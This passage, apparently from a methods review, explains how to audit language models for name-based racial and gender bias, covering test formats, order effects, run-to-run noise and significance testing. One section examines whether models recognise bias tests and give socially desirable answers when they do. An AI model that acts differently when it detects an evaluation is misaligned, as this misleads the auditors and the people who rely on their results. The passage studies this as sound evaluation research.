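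This makes a matched pair understate discrimination. Suppose a Black name lowers the applicant's own chance of a callback by 4 points and the paired white applicant's chance by 1 point. The researcher then measures a gap of 3 points instead of 4. Under one set of assumptions, Phillips found that correcting for this raises measured discrimination by 30 percent on average. The size of the correction is uncertain because Phillips could measure how other résumé details affect other applicants, but had to assume that the effect of race is proportional to those effects. Researchers can avoid the problem by sending one application per job, or by assigning each name independently so that some employers receive only Black names or only white ones.

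Detection is the other risk. Weichselbaumer (2013), in *Testing for Discrimination against Lesbians of Different Marital Status*, first sent paired applications to German employers, but they were well aware of such tests. The risk of detection proved too high, so Weichselbaumer switched to one application per employer. In Munich, 45 percent of employers responded positively to a single heterosexual woman, and the rate was about 12 percentage points lower for each of two lesbian applicants. A comparison with the earlier paired data suggested that conspicuous pairs can bias the result.

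Balfe, Button and colleagues (2021), in *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies*, show how quickly this can happen. They e-mailed 118 American loan originators, who help customers get mortgages. Each received two inquiries from same-gender couples and two from different-gender couples, in random order and about a week apart.

| E-mail | Replies to different-gender couples | Replies to same-gender couples | Gap |
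|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.8% | 42.9% | 27.9 points |
| Second | 73.7% | 50.8% | 22.9 points |
| Third | 72.1% | 60.4% | 11.7 points |
| Fourth | 26.2% | 42.9% | −16.7 points |

The estimated gap was 11.4 points over all four e-mails, but 27.2 when the researchers kept only the first two and dropped any second message from a same-gender couple. Anyone who looked only at the overall figure would have missed more than half of the discrimination in the early replies. The researchers infer that the loan originators noticed something unusual, answered same-gender couples more often and finally stopped answering many of the messages. They can't be sure of this, and with about 60 e-mails of each kind per round, every gap in the table has a margin of error of roughly 17 points.

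A language model can't recognise the test in this way if the researcher sends each file in a separate session. The risks return when the researcher puts several files in one prompt.

### The same requests in three formats

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tests how much the format matters. It uses 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, modeled on appeals from the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. Lukk wrote 75 texts by hand and put each under names for eight groups, covering every combination of four races and two genders. The texts give different causes for the need. For example, one person can't pay the rent after being laid off, and another after being fired for missing shifts because of drinking.

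Fourteen models from seven companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did three tasks. They rated single requests on a scale of 1 to 5, ranked bundles of two, four or five requests, and divided $10,000 among the requests in each bundle. In a *transparent* bundle about race or gender, the requests are identical except for the names. In a *disguised* bundle, each request also tells a different story, so the comparison between groups is less obvious.

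Lukk rotated the stories and their order in disguised bundles so that their effects wouldn't be confused with the effect of race. The table shows the pattern for four prompts.

| | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| Prompt 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
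| Prompt 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| Prompt 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

Each group gets every story once and every place in the list once. If story 1 is the most moving, all four groups benefit equally, so the average difference between groups doesn't change.

When models rated requests one at a time, they slightly favored minorities. Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. When models ranked requests, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions behind white claimants and Hispanic claimants 0.044 behind, while Black claimants showed no clear difference. The Hispanic result just missed statistical significance, so only the Asian result clearly changed direction.

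These effects are small. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking changes the gap between them by two positions, so one such swap in every 30 rankings would produce an average gap of 0.067.

Lukk argues that differences in format can explain why earlier studies disagree, but they can't explain all of the disagreement. Of the eight earlier studies Lukk lists, four had models rate one candidate at a time. One of these found favoritism toward women and minorities, and the other three found penalties. Lukk's own comparison also changes two things at once, because the models rated only single requests and ranked only bundled ones. Either the switch from rating to ranking or the presence of other claimants could have caused the reversal. Asking models to rate several requests in the same prompt would help separate the two.

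### Dividing the money

The format made the most visible difference when models divided the $10,000. In transparent bundles about race or gender, the median model split the money equally 100 percent of the time. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which did so in about a third of the bundles about race. In disguised bundles, the median rate of equal splits fell to 2 percent for race and 28 percent for gender.

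The average gap between white claimants and another racial group was $36 in transparent bundles and $121 in disguised ones. The average gender gap was $25 and $102, respectively. An equal share for four claimants is $2,500, so the $121 gap is about 5 percent of a share. Lukk concludes that tests that vary only the name understate the disparities models produce in more realistic conditions.

That conclusion is plausible, but the dollar figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Each figure averages the sizes of the models' gaps regardless of which group received more, so the $121 doesn't show which group was disadvantaged. Chance also contributes to the figures. A model that always splits the money equally has a gap of zero, but one that gives different amounts to different stories will show some gap even if it ignores the names. Each model judged 120 disguised bundles about race.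 If chance moved individual awards by a standard deviation of $500, the gap between two groups would average about $50 in size with no name effect at all. The true chance variation may be smaller or larger, but it probably accounts for part of the rise from $36 to $121.

Lukk considers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may detect a test and give the socially desirable answer, they may respond to the prompt's resemblance to bias tests in their training text, or they may be right to treat identical needs equally. Lukk questions the last explanation because a principle of equal treatment shouldn't depend on how obvious the comparison is.

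Lukk also notes that when the requests differed only in the cause of the need, models split the money equally in a median of just 3 percent of bundles. They gave people whose need had an outside cause $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused it. Lukk takes this as a sign that equal splitting is specific to race and gender. But many people would accept the cause of someone's need, unlike their name, as a reason for giving more or less. A better comparison would vary another detail that is irrelevant to the decision.

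### Hiring, lending and emergency care

Vohra and Ravikiran included such a comparison in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, where they tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in other fields. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They kept Lukk's 40 names but put them on job applications, credit files and descriptions of emergency patients. The models rated each file from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked files in bundles of four. Unlike Lukk, they told the models they could give equal ranks.

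Vohra and Ravikiran did not find Lukk's reversal. Before collecting the data, they planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white applicants, and women against men, in each combination of the three fields and three formats. No difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the overall yes rate was 56 percent, and the rates for Black and white applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points. The results were much the same when the models gave their decisions by calling a software function, as an automated screening system might require.

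The ratings still differed in the direction Lukk had found. Black names had an advantage of 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 points in lending, and both 95 percent intervals excluded zero before the correction. There was almost no difference in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. When the researchers let two of the models reason before rating job applications, their difference fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. That is a reason to test a tool with the reasoning setting the employer uses, although two models in one field can't show how general the effect is.

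Their main test compared the gap between Black and white job applicants in ratings with the same gap in rankings. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Black applicants were an awkward choice for this test, because Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. Lukk's result had clearly reversed for Asian claimants, and for Asian applicants the interval in hiring ran from −0.29 to 0.24. A rough calculation puts Lukk's reversal at about 0.1 standard deviations, well inside that interval.

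### How large a gap the results exclude

A gap that isn't statistically significant may still exist, so Vohra and Ravikiran also ran *equivalence tests*, which check whether the data rule out a gap as large as a chosen margin. They took the margins from Lukk's results, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings.

The hiring ratings rule out a gap of more than 0.084 points between Black and white applicants. This narrowly excludes an effect as large as Lukk's 0.090, but a gap of 0.08 remains possible. The lending and triage ratings also exclude an effect of Lukk's size.

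The first 150 ranking bundles in hiring gave an inconclusive result, and after seeing it the researchers added 600 more. The combined data gave an estimated gap of 0.008 positions and ruled out a gap of more than 0.052 in either direction. Adding data after an inconclusive result makes a false conclusion somewhat more likely, though the researchers disclosed the change and kept the added data out of the 36 planned comparisons.

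The rankings rule out a penalty of 0.067 only in hiring. For the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap in the rankings, the gap had to be at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so the study could have missed a penalty of 0.067 in either field. Even in hiring, the tighter test compared Black applicants with white applicants, while the 0.067 penalty in Lukk's study was for Asian claimants. The test therefore gives no direct evidence against a penalty for Asian applicants.

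The researchers also planted known disparities in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. At 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were close to the planted sizes but couldn't be distinguished from zero. The analysis can therefore find large disparities, but this check provides little evidence about disparities as small as the one in dispute. The check also can't show whether the prompts would bring out a model's own bias, because the researchers added the disparities to the rankings themselves.

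Finally, they gave Lukk's original aid requests to their five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions behind white claimants, almost exactly Lukk's figure, and Black claimants again received higher ratings. Both intervals included zero, so the close match may be due to chance. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that something in the aid requests may produce the reversal, but they don't know what.

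They also suggest that Lukk's ban on ties may have contributed, but it probably wasn't the main cause. The ban should matter most in transparent bundles, where the requests are identical. Yet when they recalculated Lukk's results, the penalty for Asian claimants was larger in disguised bundles, where the requests differ (0.075 positions, compared with 0.050 in transparent ones). In Lukk's own data, models gave ties despite the ban in 6.8 percent of transparent bundles about race but almost never in disguised ones, and counting those ties as zero gaps barely changed the result.

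### The order of the candidates

In the disguised bundles, the candidate listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher than the same candidate would have ranked elsewhere in the list. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared this with the demographic gaps on a common scale, the advantage of being first was 0.094 standard deviations and the largest demographic gap was 0.049. The estimates were too uncertain to establish that order mattered more than demographics, but order had a clearly measurable effect, while none of the demographic comparisons did after correction.

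If a test always listed the white applicant first, this advantage would look like a racial gap larger than any in Lukk's rankings. Both studies prevented this by rotating the order, but rotation in a test doesn't remove the order effect from an employer's tool. If the tool lists applicants alphabetically, people named Washington will rarely come first. A group in which such a surname is common could then be at a disadvantage, even if the model doesn't use race.

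A researcher testing such a tool should therefore run the test both with the order rotated, to measure the effect of the name itself, and with the tool's usual order, to measure what applicants experience.

### What models call a test

Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether the models recognized the tests. In a new session, they showed a model a request it had answered and asked what the request was for. In one version, the model chose from a list that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias". In the other, it answered in its own words, and a program searched the answer for keywords.

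They asked about four kinds of bundle. Two were the transparent and disguised bundles. In a third, the four files had names from the same group and differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, the kind of irrelevant detail that Lukk's comparison lacked. The fourth was a placebo, with different files but names from only one group.

| Bundle | All four files tied | Called a fairness test when offered the option | Called a fairness test unprompted |
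|---|---|---|---|
| Same file, names of different races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same file, different hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different files, names of different races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different files, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The answers models gave in their own words suggest that the disguise mostly worked for bundles, and these answers never described a file shown on its own as a fairness test. In the multiple-choice question, models usually identified the disguised bundles as fairness tests. But they chose that option slightly more often for placebo bundles, which didn't compare groups at all, so offering the option seems to have prompted the answer.

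Even the unprompted answers may not show whether the model recognised a test during the original task. A model might recognise a test only when someone asks about the task's purpose, or it might respond to signs of a test while ranking the files and not mention them later. The keyword program adds some uncertainty because the researchers did not check it against human readings of the answers.

### Why a tie isn't evidence of fairness

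The 100 percent tie rate in transparent bundles does not prove that the models treat races equally. The models also tied every bundle that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. The instructions allowed equal ranks for files that deserved equal priority, and the files were otherwise identical, so a tie was the obvious answer whether or not names affect the models' other decisions.

A model that gives Black applicants slightly less credit for the same experience can still tie four copies of one résumé shown side by side, because it can easily detect that the experience is the same. An employer's applicants have different résumés, so the model has to weigh one person's longer experience against another's better degree. A name could influence that judgment even if the model always ties identical résumés.

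The ties also don't show that models hide a racial bias when they notice a test. If models were hiding one, we would expect ties when race varied but not when a hobby did. The ties in the hobby bundles weaken Lukk's argument that equal splitting is specific to race and gender, though only indirectly, because these models ranked files and did not divide money. The experiment also can't show whether recognizing a test causes ties. Models called both kinds of identical-file bundle a fairness test equally often, so recognition and identical content always occurred together.

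To separate the effect of using identical files from the effect of looking like a test, a researcher would have to vary one while holding the other fixed. For example, they could state in a disguised prompt that the task is a fairness audit and see whether the gap between groups changes. This would show only how models respond to being told about a test, which may differ from how they respond when they infer one.

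### Changing behavior without knowing about the test

Gao and Kreiss offer a simpler explanation for why models might behave differently in tests. Models learn from text that includes many published bias tests and discussions of them. A prompt that resembles those texts may lead a model to give the kind of answer that usually appears with them, even if it has no representation of being tested. This would fit their finding that explicit instructions and mentions of gender moved models from "he" toward "they".

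They compare the problem to what psychologists call *demand characteristics*, features of an experiment that let participants guess its purpose and adjust their behavior. But they do not claim that models have a similar awareness, because ordinary learning from text would produce the same results. They also tested only small and medium-sized open models, so their results provide little evidence about what larger models can recognize.

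Under either explanation, results from prompts that resemble published bias tests may not carry over to prompts that don't. When Gao and Kreiss edited the prompts of two existing gender-bias tests to make gender more prominent, the bias scores shifted and sometimes reversed. They suggest borrowing methods from psychology, such as adding unrelated questions that hide the test's purpose.

The purpose of the test is easier to hide when the model sees only one job application. A single application looks like routine work, as the unprompted answers in Vohra and Ravikiran's study suggest, but two applications with identical wording look like a test to almost any reader.

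### Matching the format to the tool

In a test of a particular screening tool, how the employer uses the tool determines most of these choices. If the employer has a model score each applicant separately, the researcher should send each version of a file in its own session. Separate sessions keep the versions from affecting each other and make the comparison hard for the model to detect.

If the tool ranks applicants together, the test should too, because scoring them one at a time can't reveal order effects or comparisons between candidates. The test should use files of different quality, rotate names and positions as in Lukk's design, and allow ties only if the tool does. Some rankings should use names from a single group, divided into arbitrary sets, to show how large a gap appears when there is no group difference.

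The files should also be about as close in quality as the employer's real applicants. If one candidate in each bundle is far better than the next, a name will rarely change the order, and the test will understate the name's effect when candidates are close. The number of candidates also matters, because a longer list gives each applicant more rivals of similar quality. Neither Lukk nor Vohra and Ravikiran put more than five candidates in a prompt, so their results don't show what happens when an employer asks a model to rank a hundred.

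## Counting differences and separating them from noise

A name-swap test produces thousands of paired answers, some of which might differ even if names had no effect. In the counts Gao and colleagues published for GPT-3.5-turbo, the two answers differed in 1,396 of 24,024 matched pairs. Of these, 953 favored the white name and 443 favored the Black name.

### The gap, the test and the interval

Each pair gets a score of 1 if the model accepted only the white-named version, −1 if it accepted only the Black-named version, and 0 if both got the same answer. The average score is the callback gap of 2.12 percentage points.

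To see whether chance could explain the gap, suppose that names had no effect. Some pairs might still get different answers, but each of these would be equally likely to favor either name, like a coin toss. In 1,396 tosses we would expect 698 to favor the white name, with a standard deviation of √1,396 / 2, or about 18.7. The actual count of 953 is 255 higher, which is 13.65 standard deviations. *McNemar's test* uses the square of that number, which simplifies to

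(953 − 443)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Chance alone would push this statistic above 3.84 only one time in 20, so it can't plausibly explain a value of 186.

The statistic leaves out the pairs with matching answers, so it shows how lopsided the disagreements are but not how large the gap is. For that we need a confidence interval. The standard deviation of the pair scores is

s = √(1,396 / 24,024 − 0.0212²) = 0.240

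Dividing s by √24,024 gives a standard error of 0.155 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 2.12, from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

This calculation treats the pairs as independent, but they came from 6,006 job advertisements, with four pairs for each. If something about an advertisement made the model favor white names, all four of its pairs would tend to show that preference, so they would provide less information than four pairs from different advertisements. If the four always had the same score, the test would effectively contain 6,006 observations, the standard error would double, and the interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.7.

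Gao and colleagues allowed for this with a *cluster bootstrap*. They drew 6,006 advertisements at random, allowing repeats, and kept each advertisement's four pairs together. They calculated the gap in this sample and repeated the process 2,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the gaps ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points, the same as in the simple calculation, so clustering by advertisement hardly mattered here. One likely reason is that an advertisement that makes the model stricter with everyone affects both versions of a file, so the effect cancels.

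### What pairing saves

*Power* is the chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* uses a standard formula for the smallest gap that a test has 80 percent power to detect, 2.80 × s / √n, where n is the number of pairs. Turned around, it gives the number of pairs needed:

n = (2.80 × s / gap)²

Suppose a researcher compares two separate groups of applications whose true acceptance rates are 10 and 8 percent. The variances of the two groups' answers add up, so s is √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92), or 0.404. Detecting the 2-point gap then takes about 3,200 applications in each group, or 6,400 answers in total. With matched pairs that are discordant as often as GPT-3.5-turbo's, s is 0.240, and about 1,130 pairs, or 2,260 answers, are enough.

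Both figures assume independent files, a single prompt, a two-sided test at the 5 percent level and samples large enough for the bell curve to be a good approximation. The figure for pairs also assumes that 5.8 percent of them are discordant. That rate comes from GPT-3.5-turbo, which accepted 91 percent of candidates, so a model that accepts about 9 percent might have a different rate.

The reduction in sample size depends on how often the two versions get the same answer. If only 3 percent of pairs were discordant, about 580 would be enough. If the answers to the two versions were unrelated, 16.4 percent would be discordant, and the researcher would need 3,200 pairs, which is no better than using separate groups.

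### When the same prompt gets different answers

A model may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. This is normal at temperatures above zero, but it sometimes happens at temperature zero too.

The cause at temperature zero is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds 1.00 and 0.004 first, it rounds the result to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 again gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.00 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01. A language model does an enormous number of such additions for every word. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins. Fixing the *random seed*, the number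 that determines a model's chance choices, doesn't solve this, because it controls only the sampling of words.

The resulting differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of the two most likely words when those words are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out. In a hiring test, "yes" and "no" are nearly tied for borderline candidates, whose names are also most likely to affect the answer. Hardware can have a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared models' accuracy under 12 runtime configurations when the models always chose the most likely word, and later researchers cite it for differences of up to nine points.

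In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives different answers to the same prompt. They gave six models 16 invented patient cases and repeated every prompt six or ten times at the default settings. For their main model, which the service identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, two runs of the same prompt gave different decisions in 8.7 percent of comparisons. The rate was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across all decisions, the six models' rates ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent.

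At temperature zero, three of the four models run on the researchers' own computer no longer gave different answers to identical requests, and the fourth model's rate of differing answers fell from 23.8 to 2.7 percent. A model on an outside company's servers still gave different answers in 22 of 960 comparisons. Morla and colleagues, a team that includes some of the same researchers, sent a locally run model three identical requests at temperature zero and got two different decisions. A researcher therefore has to measure the noise floor on the system and settings being tested.

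Bellibatlu and colleagues also worked out how noise and a real effect combine. Let p be the chance of a yes under one name and q the chance under the other. If the model answers once under each name, the chance that the two answers differ is

average disagreement between reruns under the same name + (p − q)²

Suppose the model accepts a file 50 percent of the time under one name and 60 percent under the other. Two runs under the same name give different answers 50 percent of the time for the first name and 48 percent for the second, an average of 49 percent. Two runs under different names give different answers 50 percent of the time. Changing the name shifts the acceptance rate by ten points but raises the rate of disagreement by only one point.

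Counting changed answers is therefore a poor way to find bias. In the pain-management study, changing the patient's race or sex changed the model's answer a median of 0.5 percentage points more often than rerunning the same prompt. For a yes-or-no decision, a difference this small could occur even if the change shifted the probability of a yes by 7 percentage points in every case, up in some and down in others.

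McNemar's test works better because it uses the direction of each disagreement. Random changes should favor each name about equally often, so they can't explain a split of 953 to 443, even with only one answer per version. But random changes could still account for many of the 1,396 disagreements. Gao and colleagues treated each temperature-zero answer as fixed, so their counts may overstate how often the name itself changed a decision.

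To separate name effects from noise, a researcher can run each version of a file several times in random order, so that any change in the service affects both names alike. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers also reduces noise. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, five-answer votes removed 39 percent of the main model's disagreement. But an employer's tool that queries the model only once will be less stable, so a test with voting doesn't show how that tool behaves.

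### Comparing six groups with two runs

Morla and colleagues found a mistake in their early analysis. Their AgentFairBench tests put names from six groups on each file. In a draft, they subtracted the lowest of the six scores from the highest and averaged this range over the files. They divided this average by their noise floor, the average difference between two runs of the same prompt. The ratio was about 2.4, which they read as a substantial disparity.

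Almost all of it came from comparing six numbers with two. If you roll two dice, they differ by 1.9 on average. If you roll six, the highest and lowest differ by 4.1, even though the dice are the same. For scores that follow a bell curve, the average range depends on the number of versions as follows:

| Versions of each file | Average range, in standard deviations | Compared with two runs |
|---|---|---|
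| 2 | 1.13 | 1.00 times |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.82 times |
| 6 | 2.53 | 2.25 times |
| 8 | 2.85 | 2.52 times |
| 10 | 3.08 | 2.73 times |

With six groups, the ratio should be about 2.25 when names have no effect. The draft's ratio of 2.4 is only 1.07 times that, so its apparent disparity was barely larger than noise. Comparing more yes-or-no answers also produces more differences by chance. If a model answers yes at random 10 percent of the time, two answers differ 18 percent of the time, but a set of six contains at least one disagreement 47 percent of the time.

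Dividing by 2.25 assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, so Morla and colleagues built their corrected floor from the models' actual noise. They ran each prompt at least twice and recorded how far each score was from the average for that file and name. They then drew six of these deviations at random, scaled them to match how noisy the file was, and took their range. Repeating this over many draws and all the files gave the range to expect across six versions from noise alone.

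The comparison covered 40 combinations of model, task and instruction style. Measured against the two-run floor, 32 appeared to show more than noise, but only 10 did against the corrected floor. In most of those 10, the model repeated itself so exactly that the floor was close to zero and the ratio meant little.

### Shuffling the group labels

A wide range also doesn't show whether the same group keeps getting the low scores. If names have no effect, it shouldn't matter which of a file's six scores is labeled "white man" and which "Black woman". To test this, Morla and colleagues randomly reassigned the six labels within each file, recalculated the result and repeated this 10,000 times. The *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if names have no effect, is roughly the share of shuffles that match or exceed the real result. The labels have to stay within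 their own file because some files are much stronger than others.

For this test, Morla and colleagues averaged each group's scores over all the files and took the range of the six averages. If white men score two points lower on every file, their average is two points lower. Shuffling the labels spreads those low scores over all six groups, which brings the averages closer together. The range within each file wouldn't work as the result because shuffling doesn't change it. If a file's scores are 70, 71, 72, 72, 73 and 74, the highest is four points above the lowest however the labels are arranged. Every shuffle would therefore match the real result, and the p-value would always be 1.

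Of the 34 combinations in the main analysis, four remained significant after correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring, two with Claude Sonnet and one each with Claude Fable and Llama 3.1 8B. White men's names had the lowest average in all four, and the range between the lowest and highest group averages was 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. None of these ranges was above the corrected noise floor. In two other combinations, both with Llama, the range was clearly above the floor, but the shuffling test showed no consistent pattern among the groups.

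The test shows that the labels make some difference, but not which group differs from the rest. White men's names came last overall on the original 12 hiring files and again on 12 that the researchers added later. This is only modest evidence that this group differs from the rest, because with six groups, the same one would come last in both sets one time in six by chance alone.

The models' yes-or-no decisions showed little more. The adverse impact ratio fell below 0.80 in one of the 34 combinations. In that case, Claude Sonnet advanced 50.0 percent of applications with white men's names and 64.6 percent of those with Black women's names. There were 24 files, each run twice, so the difference was seven answers out of 48.

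### When opposite effects cancel

McNemar's test and the shuffling test both check for differences in a consistent direction, so they can miss large effects that point in opposite directions. For example, a model might favor white names for warehouse jobs and Black names for office jobs.

| Jobs | Pairs | Yes only to the white name | Yes only to the Black name | Gap | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
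| Warehouse | 1,000 | 60 | 10 | 5 points | 35.7 |
| Office | 1,000 | 10 | 60 | −5 points | 35.7 |
| All | 2,000 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Analyzing the two kinds of job separately reveals the problem, but only if the researcher thinks to split them. Rerunning the files is a more general check because it doesn't require knowing what the affected files have in common. Suppose answers for the same file disagree 2 percent of the time when the name stays the same and 7 percent when it changes. If the average gap between names is zero, names must be changing some answers in each direction.

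In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, accepted only the white-named version in 1,382 pairs and only the Black-named version in 1,421. It had twice as many disagreements as GPT-3.5-turbo, but the acceptance rates for the two versions differed by only 0.16 points, and McNemar's statistic was about 0.5. Without rerunning the same prompts, we can't tell whether the names had effects that canceled out or the model was simply unstable.

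In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million short summaries of made-up résumés with names from eight groups. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. The researchers ran every prompt twice, with the models set to always choose the most likely next word.

On average, the summaries were nearly the same for every group, with lengths differing by less than one word and scores for positive or negative tone by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. But in a small share of cases, the wording changed a lot. For one applicant to a chief executive job, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and listed "staff management" as experience under a Black man's. A program that rates how much a text presents someone as taking charge gave the first sentence 0.08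 out of 1 and the second 0.90.

The researchers counted a change as unusually large if it was larger than 95 percent of the differences between reruns with the same name. In the three open models, changing the name produced unusually large changes more often than rerunning the prompt did. In GPT-4o-mini, the two rates were about the same.

The researchers then had two models use Gemma's summaries to rate the applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. The table shows how often the eight versions of an application had scores at least two points apart, and how often two versions fell on opposite sides of a cutoff of 6.

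| What the judge read | Two points apart, GPT-4o-mini judging | Opposite sides, GPT-4o-mini judging | Two points apart, Gemma judging | Opposite sides, Gemma judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Only the fourth sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the résumés, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, the group averages were almost equal, but individual applicants' scores depended more on which name the summarizing model was given. An audit that compared only group averages would have made the second method look fairer.

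Names were probably not the main source of this instability, because between 72 and 88 percent of the files whose wording changed a lot under a different name also changed a lot when the researchers reran the prompt with the same name. Large changes were more common between names of different races than between names of the same race, which suggests that race played some part. However, names of the same race also shared a surname, so swapping them changed less of the input text. Even if race played no part, an employer can find most of the unstable files by running each one twice and can send those to a person.

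### Testing many differences at once

A researcher who runs many tests will get some false positives. The pain-management study made 1,386 comparisons and found 25 significant results. At the 5 percent level, that many comparisons could produce about 69 significant results even if there were no real effects.

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for a racial gap, so each needed a p-value below 0.36 percent, and two gaps that had looked significant were no longer significant. The *Holm procedure* applies this stricter threshold to the smallest p-value and a slightly looser one to each that follows. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the kth of m with 0.05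 × k / m, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes.

The result can depend on which comparisons the researcher corrects for together. In the pain-management study, six differences remained significant under the Holm procedure, which corrected for the seven comparisons within each model, setting and outcome. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than a white man's or offered the Black patient an opioid more often. None remained significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure over all 1,386 comparisons. The smallest of the six p-values was about 0.0007, which is strong evidence among seven tests, but accepting six findings out of 1,386 would require p-values of about 0.0002 or less. A hospital choosing one model has reason to look at that model's seven comparisons, but someone making a claim about the whole panel of models should correct for all 1,386.

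Researchers should make this choice before they see the results. Morla and colleagues changed theirs afterward because their original plan would have counted overlapping data twice. They also reported the alternatives, which would have made three or six combinations significant instead of four.

An error in a shared reference group can also affect every comparison made with it. In one part of the pain-management study, Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of white men. All seven differences depend on the same white men's answers, so they are not seven independent pieces of evidence. Almost the whole difference came from one of the two white men's names. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.133 points above Greg Baker's and 0.010 above Todd Walsh's.

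### What a non-significant result leaves open

A test may find no significant gap because there is none, or because it used too few pairs. Suppose the true gap is 2 points and a researcher tests 500 pairs, of which 5.8 percent are discordant. The standard error is then about 1.1 points, and the test will miss the gap more than half the time.

Some tests have too few cases to produce a significant result. Part of the pain-management study used only six patient cases, with the case as the unit of analysis. Even if all six had differed in the same direction, the p-value would have been 2/64, or 0.031. Correcting for seven comparisons would have raised it to about 0.22, which is not significant.

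A model passes an equivalence test like Vohra and Ravikiran's when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the chosen margin. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one for each direction. For GPT-oss-120b, the interval runs from about 0.5 points in favor of Black names to 0.2 in favor of white names, so the model passes with a margin of 1 point but narrowly fails with a margin of 0.5.

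A generous margin makes the test easy to pass. With a margin of 3 points, GPT-3.5-turbo would pass too, although its gap is clearly not zero. Researchers need to choose the margin in advance and explain why a gap of that size wouldn't matter. The researchers in the pain-management study allowed 1 point on a 10-point scale, half the change that patients with chronic pain consider important. They acknowledged that this was generous for a test of bias and also tried tighter margins. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were within a quarter of a point.

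The evidence on opioids was weaker. In the first part of the study, with six cases, the data couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, and the researchers called the result an absence of evidence. With the 50 cases, 229 of 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid were within 10 points, but only 170 were within 5. About half of the models and settings offered an opioid to white men at least 95 percent of the time, which left little room for them to offer one more often to any other group.

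Morla and colleagues used simulations to estimate what their tests could have missed. In lending and emergency care, they had 12 files and usually ran their main model three times on each. This design had a 92 percent chance of detecting a shift in one group's scores equal to 0.8 standard deviations of the run-to-run noise, but only a 48 percent chance for a shift of 0.5 standard deviations. Their null results in those two fields are therefore good evidence against large effects but weak evidence against moderate ones. They recommend using 36 files with three runs of each to detect moderate effects reliably.

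## Comparing a model's gap with the gap in human decisions

When an employer replaces recruiters with a language model for its first screen, applicants with Black names may be better off even if the model favors white names by 2 percentage points, because the recruiters may have favored white names by more. Researchers therefore often compare a model's gap with the gap from a correspondence audit. The comparison can mislead if they use the wrong human figure, or if a gap of the same size means different things in the two settings.

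### What recent audits of employers found

Gao and colleagues took their figure for the human gap from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,600 applications to 108 of the largest US employers. They picked up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each firm, each in a different county, so that a firm's result wouldn't depend on one manager or one town. They sent most vacancies eight applications in four pairs, a day or two apart to avoid suspicion. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

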